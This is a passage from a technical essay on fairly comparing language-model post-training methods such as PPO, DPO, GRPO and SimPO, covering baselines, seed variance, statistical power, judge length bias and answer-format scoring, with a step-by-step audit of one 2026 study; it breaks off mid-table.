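PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, but the choice of dataset affected scores much more than the choice of method. DPO scored 61.0 on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, while PPO scored 57.9 on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about an assistant's answers. Comparing only those two runs would have put DPO ahead by 3.1 points.

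The average also hides differences between skills. On coding, PPO led by 2.9 points on average and on every dataset. On truthfulness, DPO led by 2.5 points on average and on four of the five datasets. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety came entirely from one dataset of votes by chatbot users. The model trained on those votes with DPO lost much of its safety and scored 67.3, while the PPO model scored 79.4. On the other four datasets, the safety scores differed by at most 0.7 points.

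Larger reward models and different prompts had small effects overall but sometimes large effects on a single skill. The 70-billion-weight reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%. Sampling responses to GSM8K's own training problems raised it to 62%. With an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, adding maths and coding prompts cut the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. PPO also beat DPO on Llama 3, by 64.9 to 64.1, although one sentence in the paper reverses the order.

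This comparison was fairer than the one by Xu and colleagues. Ivison and colleagues tried three values of β and three learning rates for DPO, and ended up with settings that earlier DPO models had used. For PPO, they tried four values of β and varied the batch size, the number of rollouts and the length of training. Both methods used the same preference labels.

The comparison did not equalize training time. PPO took three days, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. A faster version of PPO, which sampled 512 responses at a time instead of 64, cut training from 60 hours to 12, but its average score was 61.1, compared with 61.0 for DPO on the same data. PPO's lead on that dataset nearly disappeared with the faster version, which still took longer than DPO.

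The larger batch lowered the score in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, although it had helped in Xu and colleagues'. Ivison and colleagues used 64 responses for each weight update, so a batch of 512 produced eight updates, and by the later ones the model had changed since generating the responses. Xu and colleagues made only four updates on each pass through a batch. An implementation detail that improves PPO in one codebase may have no effect in another, or make the results worse.

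Ivison and colleagues trained the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback twice and got scores of 62.2 and 61.7. That half-point difference is almost as large as PPO's average lead over DPO, though PPO led on all five datasets, which is harder to attribute to chance.

### Whether PPO is the right opponent

If a simpler online method beats PPO, a win for DPO over PPO doesn't show that offline training is better than online training. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that PPO solves a problem language models rarely have. PPO's designers wanted to prevent large, noisy updates in models that start from random weights. A pretrained model already gives most of the probability to a few sensible tokens, so its updates are much less noisy.

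Their experiments on Llama-7B supported this. PPO can estimate advantages partly from the value model's predictions, which reduces noise but adds the value model's errors. Reward was highest when training relied on the actual reward instead of these predictions. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference.

Ahmadian and colleagues therefore went back to REINFORCE, which treats the whole response as one decision. Its update is

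(R − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)

where R is the reward after the KL penalty, b is a baseline such as the average reward so far, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. REINFORCE needs no value model. Its win rates were 3.2 to 20.3 points higher than PPO's across two datasets and several models. A variant called RLOO samples k responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each one. RLOO beat both PPO and DPO in every setting.

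RLOO is closely related to GRPO. Subtracting the average of the other responses gives

Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards)/(k − 1) = k/(k − 1) · (Rᵢ − group mean)

which is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation, apart from a constant. For four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, RLOO's advantages are +0.67 and −0.67, where GRPO's are +1 and −1.

These results are another reason not to rely on PPO as the only online baseline. But Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO runs may also have been poorly tuned, since they describe PPO as hard to tune without specialist knowledge. Spangher and colleagues also ranked REINFORCE above PPO, which makes poor tuning in one paper a less likely explanation.

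GRPO is also related to DPO. Suppose it samples only two responses to a prompt, one right and one wrong. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so without clipping or a KL penalty, the average update over the two whole responses is

½ · [ ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x) ]

DPO's update is

β · σ(−βu) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x) ]

where u is again the gap that training has opened between the two responses relative to the reference model. The expression in square brackets is the same. DPO gives a pair less weight as its gap widens, while GRPO gives every mixed pair the same weight. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to larger groups. With m right and n wrong responses among K, GRPO multiplies the difference between their average gradients by √(mn)/K.

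In *It Takes Two*, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested GRPO with two responses per prompt. It performed about as well as GRPO with 16, used an eighth of the rollouts and cut training time by more than 70%. This is relevant to the compute comparisons in earlier sections, where much of GRPO's compute came from large groups of responses.

Pairs work less well on very hard or very easy prompts, because two right or two wrong answers produce no update. At a success rate of 50%, half of all pairs contain both a right and a wrong answer. At 5%, fewer than one pair in ten does, compared with 56% of groups of 16. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends pairs mainly for success rates between 30% and 70%.

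Because the losses are related, "reinforcement learning against DPO" is a less useful way to frame the dispute. DPO and two-response GRPO push the model in the same direction for a given pair. They differ in how much weight each pair gets and in whether the pair comes from a fixed dataset or from the current model. Iterated DPO also samples new responses, and it closed most of the gap with PPO in Xu and colleagues' dialogue test.

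Later work does not identify a consistent winner either. The theory in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows that either approach can win, and Spangher and colleagues ranked online DPO above PPO. The 2024 results still favour a well-built PPO over offline DPO on most of the tasks tested, especially coding, but its advantage on general benchmarks was under a point and required several times the compute.

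### Starting models that score too low

Reinforcement learning papers often report how far training raised a model's score, and they overstate this gain if they underestimate the starting model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven widely shared papers. Most reported a lower score for the starting model than its developer or an independent evaluation had found. In several, even the trained model scored lower than the starting model had in those other evaluations.

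One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly from a starting score of about 49% on the maths benchmark MATH-500, even with random rewards. Chandak and colleagues compare that starting score with the 64.3% reported for the same model in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which re-evaluated models under standardized conditions and found that many recent claims did not hold up. Two other papers measured 63.6% and 64.8%. The table shows how the reported gains shrink when they are calculated from 64.3%, with the trained models' scores unchanged.

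| Reward used in training | Reported gain (points) | Final score (%) | Gain over 64.3% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78 | 14 |
| Majority vote of the model's answers | 26.5 | 76 | 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 74 | 9 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70 | 6 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 | 65 | 1 |

The rewards stay in the same order, but the conclusion changes, because random rewards produced 74% of the gain from correct answers according to the reported figures and about 45% according to the last column. Rewarding the format alone barely improved on the starting model's better-measured score, as one would expect if that training mainly taught the model to write answers in a form the scoring program could read.

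The last column may overcorrect. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the analysis pointed out that a better test setup might raise every score by 15 points, including those of the trained models, in which case the reported gains would be right. Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting all the models in one setup would be best, but to their knowledge the trained weights had not been released. The commenter concluded that the papers provided too little evidence for their claims, which is a weaker criticism than saying the claims were false.

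A starting model's score can rise without any training if the model is given a suitable prompt format, a few worked examples, the recommended temperature, a longer output limit or a better program for extracting answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that some papers give the trained model a larger test-time budget than they give the baseline. It also warns that training can turn abstentions into confident guesses, which will raise accuracy on any test that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

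Random rewards can also be a biased control under some algorithms. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues built a toy problem with two equally good options. REINFORCE behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted towards the option the starting model already favoured. If the starting model's favoured answers are often correct, GRPO could raise the model's score even with random rewards. This may partly explain why spurious rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which may have had weaker tendencies to reinforce.

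### Four baselines a comparison needs

The first baseline is the starting model, properly prompted. Its prompt, worked examples, temperature and output limit should come from a search on validation data, and the trained models should get the same search. If the starting model scores well below the developer's published result on the same benchmark, the test setup needs fixing before any training starts.

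The second is SFT on the chosen responses. It shows how much of a preference method's gain comes from seeing good answers and how much comes from contrasting them with worse ones. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization task, this baseline did not improve significantly on the initial SFT model, so DPO's gain there probably came from the contrast. But on SafeRLHF, SFT on safe responses before DPO raised the safety rate by 16.4 points.

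The third baseline, best-of-n sampling, tests the reward model separately from the algorithm that trains on its scores. Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-16 sampling from their SFT model, using the same reward models for both.

| Benchmark and reward model | SFT model | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 13B reward model (%) | 46.0 | **60.5** | 53.0 |
| GSM8K, 70B reward model (%) | 46.0 | **67.0** | 58.0 |
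| AlpacaEval 2, 13B reward model (%) | 5.0 | 20.5 | **26.1** |
| AlpacaEval 2, 70B reward model (%) | 5.0 | 22.4 | **26.7** |

On maths, the reward models could identify many correct answers that the PPO-trained model did not give at the first attempt, so a better algorithm could have improved on PPO. On the chat benchmark, PPO did better than best-of-16. Best-of-n is therefore a useful baseline but a poor substitute for PPO, and Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue test could have understated what PPO would achieve.

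The fourth baseline is the rival method, reproduced at its published score. Before moving to a new model or dataset, the experimenter runs the rival in a setting where its developers reported a result, and checks that the two scores differ by no more than repeated runs do. Copying the published score into a table is not enough, because the two papers may have used different prompts and scoring methods. If the reproduced score is too low, the most likely causes are a bug, a missing detail such as advantage normalization, or a poor choice of settings, and beating that baseline is little evidence that the new method is better.

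## Telling a real difference from chance

Training the same model twice with the same method can give different scores, so a gap between two methods may be due to chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to teach a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They ran one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and the models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

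### Five sources of variation

A score can vary with the training seed, the order of the training data, the tokens the model samples at test time, the questions in the test and, for open-ended answers, the judge model. Repeating one part of an experiment shows only the variation from that part.

| What the researcher repeats | Variation it captures | Variation it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling new answers from the same trained model | Test-time sampling | Training, choice of questions |
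| Judging the same answers again | Random changes in the judge's verdicts | Everything else, including the judge's biases |
| Resampling the test questions | Choice of questions, test-time sampling | Training |
| Training with a new seed, on the same test | Seed, data order if the seed sets it, test-time sampling | Choice of questions |

The error bar that papers usually print comes from the test questions. It treats the trained model as fixed and estimates how much its score would change on other questions of the same kind. To see why this says nothing about retraining, suppose a researcher trains n models with one method and samples K answers from each model to each of N questions. Leaving interactions aside, the variance of the average score is

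T/n + Q/N + S/(nKN)

where T is the variance between training runs, Q the variance between questions and S the variance between sampled answers to one question. A longer test shrinks the second and third terms but leaves T/n alone. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give ±3.4 points as the usual error bar for a test of their size. The standard deviation between their three runs was 4.4 points, which implies about ±8.6 for a single run.

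Retraining, conversely, doesn't show how much scores depend on the choice of questions, because every run is tested on the same ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question, another 100 questions could easily reverse their order, since the number correct has a standard deviation of about five.

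Comparing two methods question by question removes much of this noise, because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models. Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired analysis. Pairing the problems and averaging several answers to each lowers the threshold to between two and four points.

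Some of the spread between training runs is scoring noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) scored small reinforcement learning agents repeatedly and found that scoring noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for one architecture and 37% for another. Small tests make the spread larger. In *SD-Search* (2026), the standard deviation over five training seeds was 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions, and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125.

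Judge models add noise even at temperature zero, where they should always choose the most probable token. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut one judge's rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, but another's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that the limited number of prompts caused more uncertainty in rankings than the judge's random changes did. A judge's preferences can also affect rankings, and running the same judge repeatedly can't reveal them. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), switching to a second judge reversed the order of two models.

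### Reported gains under repeated scoring

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* measured test-time variation by scoring nine released models 20 times each. One of its tests, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15-point figure is probably the range from the lowest to the highest score, because independent answers to 30 problems can't have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. Other settings that papers often don't report also changed the scores.

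| Setting changed | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | up to 15 |
| Top-p, a cutoff that excludes unlikely tokens | up to 8 |
| Computing cluster | up to 8 |
| Evaluation software, for one 7B model | 4.5 |

The paper then scored published models under one setup, with ten seeds for the smallest tests. DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B, the starting point for several reinforcement learning projects, scored 28.7% on AIME'24. The Open-RS project had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over it on several tests, but under this setup its three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. DeepScaleR scored 37.0%, a lead of 8.3 points over R1-Distill, which is about three times the standard error from sampling. It also led by 8.0 points on AIME'25. Reinforcement learning also produced clear gains on base models that had not already been trained on another model's reasoning.

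These repeats used new sampling seeds on finished models, so they can show that one released model beats another, but not that its training method would do better again if training were repeated. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did repeat the training, using 12 seeds each for ordinary GRPO and eight ways of selecting or reweighting its responses. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 7.76 points, and none of the eight changes clearly improved on it. The selection method that led after three seeds, which keeps the half of the responses with the largest advantages, was 0.38 points below ordinary GRPO after 12.

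### The smallest difference a design can detect

Suppose each of two methods gets n training runs, and scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The smallest difference that the design can reliably detect is therefore

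(1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2/n)

| σ (pp) | 3 seeds per method | 5 seeds | 15 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 pp | 0.9 pp | 0.5 pp |
| 1 | 2.3 pp | 1.8 pp | 1.0 pp |
| 2 | 4.6 pp | 3.5 pp | 2.0 pp |

Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many seeds. Many of the leads in earlier sections were around one point, and detecting a difference that small would take about 15 seeds per method at σ = 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, rejects a two-point accuracy gain from one seed but accepts single-run speed measurements if they cover repeated batches.

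The formula assumes that σ is known. When σ is instead estimated from the same runs, with three seeds per method, the detectable difference at σ = 1 rises from 2.3 to about 3 pp. Three runs also give a very poor estimate of σ. For Kirouane and Petrocheilos's estimate of 4.4 points, the 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7.

The size of σ depends on the model and how well the researchers tuned it. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-weight models trained with reinforcement learning on code, and at most about 0.5 for 32-billion-weight models. When Alderete and colleagues chose a better learning rate for their LoRA runs, σ fell from 2.0 to 0.65 points. With 15 seeds, that lowers the detectable difference from 2.0 to 0.7 points, so tuning before the main comparison can greatly reduce the number of runs needed.

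Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they find. With three seeds and σ = 1, an observed difference must exceed 1.6 points to be significant. If the true difference is 0.5 points, every significant result in favour of the better method will overstate that difference at least threefold.

### Correcting for many comparisons

At the 5% level, a test of two equally good methods has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. With 19 independent tests, the chance of at least one such false result is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false result at or below 5%.

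*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compared 19 variants of DPO with the original, using five runs of each, so its threshold was 0.05/19 = 0.0026. ORPO came out 4.12 points ahead of DPO with a p-value of 0.013, meaning that two equally good methods would produce a gap at least this large 1.3% of the time. That would pass as a single test, but it fails the corrected threshold. Only SimPO differed significantly, and it did worse than DPO. (The next section covers a fault in how this study set its seeds.)

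The correction makes real differences harder to detect. With a threshold of 0.0026, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.01, which raises the smallest detectable difference by 38%. Given the spread of the DPO and ORPO runs, five seeds could at best reliably detect gaps of about four points or more, so the result leaves open whether ORPO is better. A new experiment comparing only those two methods, with fresh seeds, could use the ordinary 5% threshold.

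When counting tests, researchers should include every comparison that could have become the headline result. They can choose among benchmarks as well as runs. Liang and colleagues ranked nine training configurations by their average score on 12 benchmarks, then ranked the same trained models by their average on six benchmarks, mostly maths. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33 and different winners.

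### Showing that two methods are equal

A comparison that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two methods perform equally well, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, a real three-point difference will usually go undetected.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two methods perform equally. Before running the experiment, the researcher sets a margin, the largest difference too small to matter. With a margin of ±2 percentage points, the methods count as equivalent only if the data rule out both a true difference of −2 points or lower and one of +2 points or higher. Each possibility is tested with a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the researcher uses a 90% confidence interval instead of the more familiar 95%, and both tests succeed exactly when that interval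 lies inside the margin.

Alderete and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning twice, before and after tuning the learning rates. The table below gives the intervals for full fine-tuning's lead in percentage points. They used a margin of ±2 pp, and the other two columns show how much the conclusions depend on that choice.

| 90% interval | Margin ±1 pp | Margin ±2 pp | Margin ±3 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
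| [1.17, 2.95] | Not equivalent | **Inconclusive** | Equivalent |
| [−0.75, 0.00] | Equivalent | **Equivalent** | Equivalent |

The first interval excludes zero, so full fine-tuning was ahead, but it extends past 2, so we can't tell from the data whether the lead was small enough to ignore. The second interval lies entirely inside the margin. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the first interval could have reported any of the three verdicts. Alderete and colleagues based their margin on the precision of their test, setting it at about two standard errors for one run. A margin based on the smallest difference that would change someone's choice of method would be easier to defend.

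Showing that two methods are equivalent also takes many runs. If the methods are truly equal, an experiment has an 80% chance of showing equivalence only if the margin is at least (1.64 + 1.28) × σ × √(2/n). With three seeds per method and σ = 1 pp, that margin is 2.4 pp, so such an experiment will often fail to show equivalence within 2 pp.

Liang and colleagues point out that their results don't establish equivalence. For seven of their eight changes to GRPO, the 95% interval lies within ±2 points, so these would have passed an equivalence test if the researchers had fixed that margin beforehand. The eighth, which gives more weight to responses with large advantages, has an interval from −3.28 to 1.57, so it could be considerably worse than ordinary GRPO or somewhat better.

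### Longer answers that please a judge

Running more seeds can't correct a scoring method that favours one training method over another. Judge models tend to prefer longer answers, and some training methods produce longer answers than others. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after accounting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. Longer answers may also have been more complete, so the association may not be purely bias.

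*MeditronFO* (2026) compared medical fine-tunes with their base models, first on all questions and then only on those where the two answers had similar lengths. One fine-tune's win rate fell from 75.3% to 59.5%, and another's fell from 59.0% to 45.5%, which turned a win into a loss. Two others won about as often on both sets of questions. In four of the comparisons, only 6 to 50 questions had answers of similar length, so the win rates on those questions are uncertain.

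AlpacaEval 2 makes its correction for length with a regression. It models the probability that the judge prefers model m to a fixed competitor b as

σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, not a standard deviation. The first term is the difference in ability. ΔL is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly the judge responds to length. Because tanh levels off, extra length matters progressively less. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of prompt x. The benchmark sets ΔL to zero to get the corrected win rate, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes. If the ability difference is 0.2, φ is 0.5, m's answers are one standard deviation longer and the last term is zero, the raw win rate is 64% and the corrected one is 55%.

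The correction works best when length differences vary from prompt to prompt. If a method lengthens every answer by about the same amount, the regression has little information to separate length from ability. Reporting each method's average length beside both win rates lets readers see when this could be a problem.

### Correct answers that a strict scorer rejects

Scoring programs usually look for an answer in a particular place, such as a box or a final line. A model that learns to write its answers there will score higher even if it gets no more questions right. Lyu (2026) measured this in *Same Answer, New Box* by scoring the same outputs twice, once with extraction code from public projects and once with a program that also accepts answers stated in the text. On one set of science questions, the gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 points with a public extractor and 9.8 with Lyu's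 program.

The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 across four pairs of 7-billion-weight models and three non-maths multiple-choice benchmarks, so by this measure 82% of the gain came from answer format. The base models usually wrote something like "The correct answer is B", while the trained models more often put B in a box. When other language models read the responses in place of Lyu's program, the share was 77%. Lyu chose which extractors to apply to these benchmarks, so the 82% doesn't describe published results. On a 32-billion-weight pair with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

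Strict scoring can hide most of a base model's ability. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a 3-billion-parameter base model scored 10.7% on GSM8K with a strict scorer and 62.9% with a flexible one. After SFT, the strict score was 18.4%, an apparent gain of 7.7 points but less than a third of the base model's flexible score.

Format effects can also persist across many runs and so look like solid findings. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a three-point loss on commonsense questions in all 12 of their fine-tuned models. When they asked the same questions with a more constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Format may also explain part of their variation between seeds, since the run that scored 68.7% left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs. Researchers who save their models' outputs can check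 for this without retraining by scoring the outputs with a second extractor and counting the answers each extractor fails to extract.

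## Checking one published comparison step by step

Xiaoyi Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, published in March 2026 and cited in several earlier sections, is a good study for trying all the steps together because it is large and detailed enough for readers to check. Li wrote a program called oxRL in which every method shares the same code for loading models, handling data and scoring answers. Li then compared eight methods on Qwen2.5 Instruct models of four sizes, in about 240 runs that took roughly 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705. Li trained the models on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and tested them on its 1,319 test problems.

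Li draws three main conclusions. First, the ranking of methods reverses between models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, with SimPO moving from last place to first. Second, none of the 19 DPO variants significantly beats DPO. Third, model size matters most, changing scores by about 50 points, compared with about 9 for the choice between online and offline training and about 1 for the choice of loss.

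| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | All | All | All | LoRA |
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | **18.4** | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | **34.5** | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | **85.8** |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | **58.0** | – | – |

SGRPO is a form of GRPO. Two other online methods did much worse, scoring 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5B parameters. The shared code is a strength because implementation differences distorted many comparisons between DPO and PPO.

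### The empty cell at 7 billion weights

The 7B column differs from the others in both model size and parameterization, because oxRL uses LoRA by default for models with 7 billion or more weights. To separate the two factors, Li also trained the 3B model with LoRA.

| Accuracy (%) | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, full fine-tuning | 18.35 | 14.44 | 6.90 |
| 3B, LoRA | 18.04 | 16.00 | 6.90 |
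| 7B, full fine-tuning | – | – | – |
| 7B, LoRA | 76.42 | 83.85 | 85.82 |

Li argues that LoRA is unlikely to explain the reversal at 7B because it made little difference at 3B. This argument is partly right, because the ranking reverses between the two LoRA rows, which use the same parameterization. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA.

The 3B results can't show what full fine-tuning would do at 7B, though. Suppose LoRA lowered SFT's score by ten points at 7B and didn't affect the other two methods. The three rows that Li filled in would look the same, but with full fine-tuning SFT would score 86.4% and still be in first place. Ruling this out from the 3B results requires assuming that LoRA's effect on each method is the same at both sizes, which only the missing runs can test.

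The 3B rows for LoRA and full fine-tuning are also suspiciously similar. Before Li reran some of the full fine-tuning experiments, SFT scored 18.04% and SimPO 6.90% in both rows (238 and 91 correct answers out of 1,319). This could be a coincidence, but the same runs may have ended up in both rows, or the adapter setting may have had no effect. Comparing the saved answers, which Li reports releasing, would show which explanation is right.

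Li describes full fine-tuning at 7B as infeasible on the study's hardware. With Adam and mixed precision, it needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 112GB, plus working memory. That is too much for the single 80GB GPU that Li gave each supervised run, but the paper lists eight such GPUs and software that can split a model across them. If training time grows from the LoRA runs in proportion to the extra arithmetic, full fine-tuning with five seeds each of SFT, DPO and SimPO would take about 120 GPU-hours, or $370 at Li's price.

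### One learning rate and an unusual β

Every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Since Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, at least one of the two was probably far from its best rate.

Li's shared learning rate is also at or above the top of the usual range for preference methods, but only a twentieth of the rate used for SFT in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024). That paper, which introduced the SimPO method, used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and searched each preference method's rate separately between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) ran its own search and chose 10⁻⁷ or 3 × 10⁻⁷ for SimPO on three models. Both studies used other data and larger batches than Li, so their rates may not carry over exactly. Still, SFT gained only 0.6 points at 7B, as one would expect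 if the adapter had hardly changed the model.

SimPO's own settings are further from normal. SimPO's loss for a pair is

−log σ(βm − γ)

where m is the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and γ is the target margin. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 with a γ of 0.5 to 1.5, and later used 10 and 3. Li's γ is within the recommended range, but β is at least 20 times too low.

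The loss gives each pair a weight of σ(γ − βm), which should shrink once the model clearly prefers the chosen response.

| Gap per token, m | Weight with Li's settings (β = 0.1, γ = 0.5) | Weight with β = 2, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

The right-hand column uses settings that Meng and colleagues chose for one of their Llama models. At a gap of 2, the chosen response's tokens are on average about seven times as probable as the rejected one's. Li's loss still gives such a pair 92% of the weight it would have at a gap of zero, while Meng's gives it 6%. βm reaches γ at a gap of 5 with Li's settings, which is a probability ratio of about 150 per token, and at a gap of at most 0.8 with Meng's. SimPO has no reference model to limit how far training moves the model, so Li's loss can keep pushing down rejected answers that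 the model already ranks correctly. How much damage this did depends on how large the gaps became, which Li does not report.

Other work points to a higher β. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend a β of 1.0 to 1.5. In *RePO* (2025), raising β from 1 to 10 steadily improved SimPO's results on a chat benchmark. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best maths results with a β of 20. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes SimPO's results as highly sensitive to β.

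Li writes that the DPO variants ran at their published defaults, to reflect how practitioners use them, but a β of 0.1 is not SimPO's default. The variant experiments may have used a different β from the main comparison, but SimPO scored almost the same in both at 1.5B, 38.2% and 38.7%, so they probably used the same one. SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO, the only significant difference among the 19 variants, and the low β may account for most of that gap. It can't explain SimPO's win at 7B, where Li used the same value. A tuned SimPO might do better at every size, in which case it would not start in last place and then rise.

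### Different data and unequal compute

SFT used the solutions that come with GSM8K, while the preference methods used pairs of model-written solutions to the same problems. Comparing SFT with DPO here therefore compares data sources as well as losses. If each model wrote its own pairs, the preference methods' data would also have improved with model size while SFT's stayed the same. That could move SFT from first to last as models grow, without any change in how well the losses work. Running SFT on the chosen responses from the pairs would test this.

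Li did not match the methods' compute, and the reported ratios understate how much more the online runs used. At 0.5B, SGRPO took 183 minutes and SFT took 4, which gives the 46-fold difference that Li reports. But SGRPO used two GPUs and SFT used one, so the ratio in GPU-hours is about 90. At 1.5B, SGRPO took about six times as long as SFT and used 12 times the GPU-hours. The larger model also finished its SGRPO run in 84 minutes, less than half the time the smaller one took, so neither model's ratio is a reliable guide to how much compute online training generally needs.

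At 1.5B, SGRPO scored 57.5% to 58.6% across three seeds and SFT scored 53.9% to 55.2%, so SGRPO's lead is not due to chance. But the extra compute, or a learning rate too low for SFT, could still explain it.

The 7B runs may have received more training than the others. SFT took 12 minutes at 3B and about 330 at 7B, which is 27 times as long, but LoRA training of a 7B model needs only about 1.6 times the arithmetic of full fine-tuning at 3B. Li describes the same schedule of three epochs, each with 400 small batches, for every model size. The extra time at 7B could have come from moving weights in and out of GPU memory or from using a larger dataset. If each small batch held one problem, as Li's batch settings suggest, using all 7,473 training problems would have made each epoch 19 times as long. The number of updates in each run would show whether the 7B models received more training.

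### Scores that depend on format

Li's main results use strict scoring, but Li also reports flexible scores for some of the same models.

| Accuracy (%) | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 10.7 | **62.9** |
| 3B, SFT | **18.0** | 44.3 |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9 | **85.0** |
| 7B, IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7B, KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
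| 7B, SimPO | **85.8** | 81.0 |

At 3B, SFT raised the strict score by 7 points and lowered the flexible one by almost 19. All three methods left the model worse at giving the right number anywhere in its answer, so the strict ranking at this size is weak evidence of which method teaches maths best.

At 7B, DPO ranks first under flexible scoring and SimPO ranks fourth of five. SimPO's lead over SFT falls from 9.4 points to 0.7. Some of the reversal remains, because SFT still drops from first at 3B to last at 7B.

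SimPO's higher strict score may come from extra numbers after its final answers, rather than from the exceptionally good formatting that Li credits. In XTuner, a training library whose scorer has the same two modes, strict scoring looks for a number after four hash marks and flexible scoring takes the last number in the response. If Li's scorer works the same way, an answer that passes only the strict test has the right number after the hash marks, followed by a different number. Flexible scoring would then unfairly reject at least 64 of SimPO's answers. Accepting an answer that passes either test would give SimPO at least 85.8% and DPO at least 85.0%, but because these are minimums, they don't settle which method scored higher.

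The number of worked examples in the test prompt also varied with model size. Li gave the 0.5B model none and the 1.5B and 7B models eight, but does not state the number for the 3B model. Worked examples show a model the required format, so if the 3B model had none, that would explain both its very large format gap and why it scored below the 1.5B model.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the developer's own GSM8K scores for the same four models without further training, and these scores suggest that the problem extends beyond the 3B model.

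| Model | Untrained, Li (%) | Best after training, Li (%) | Untrained, developer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
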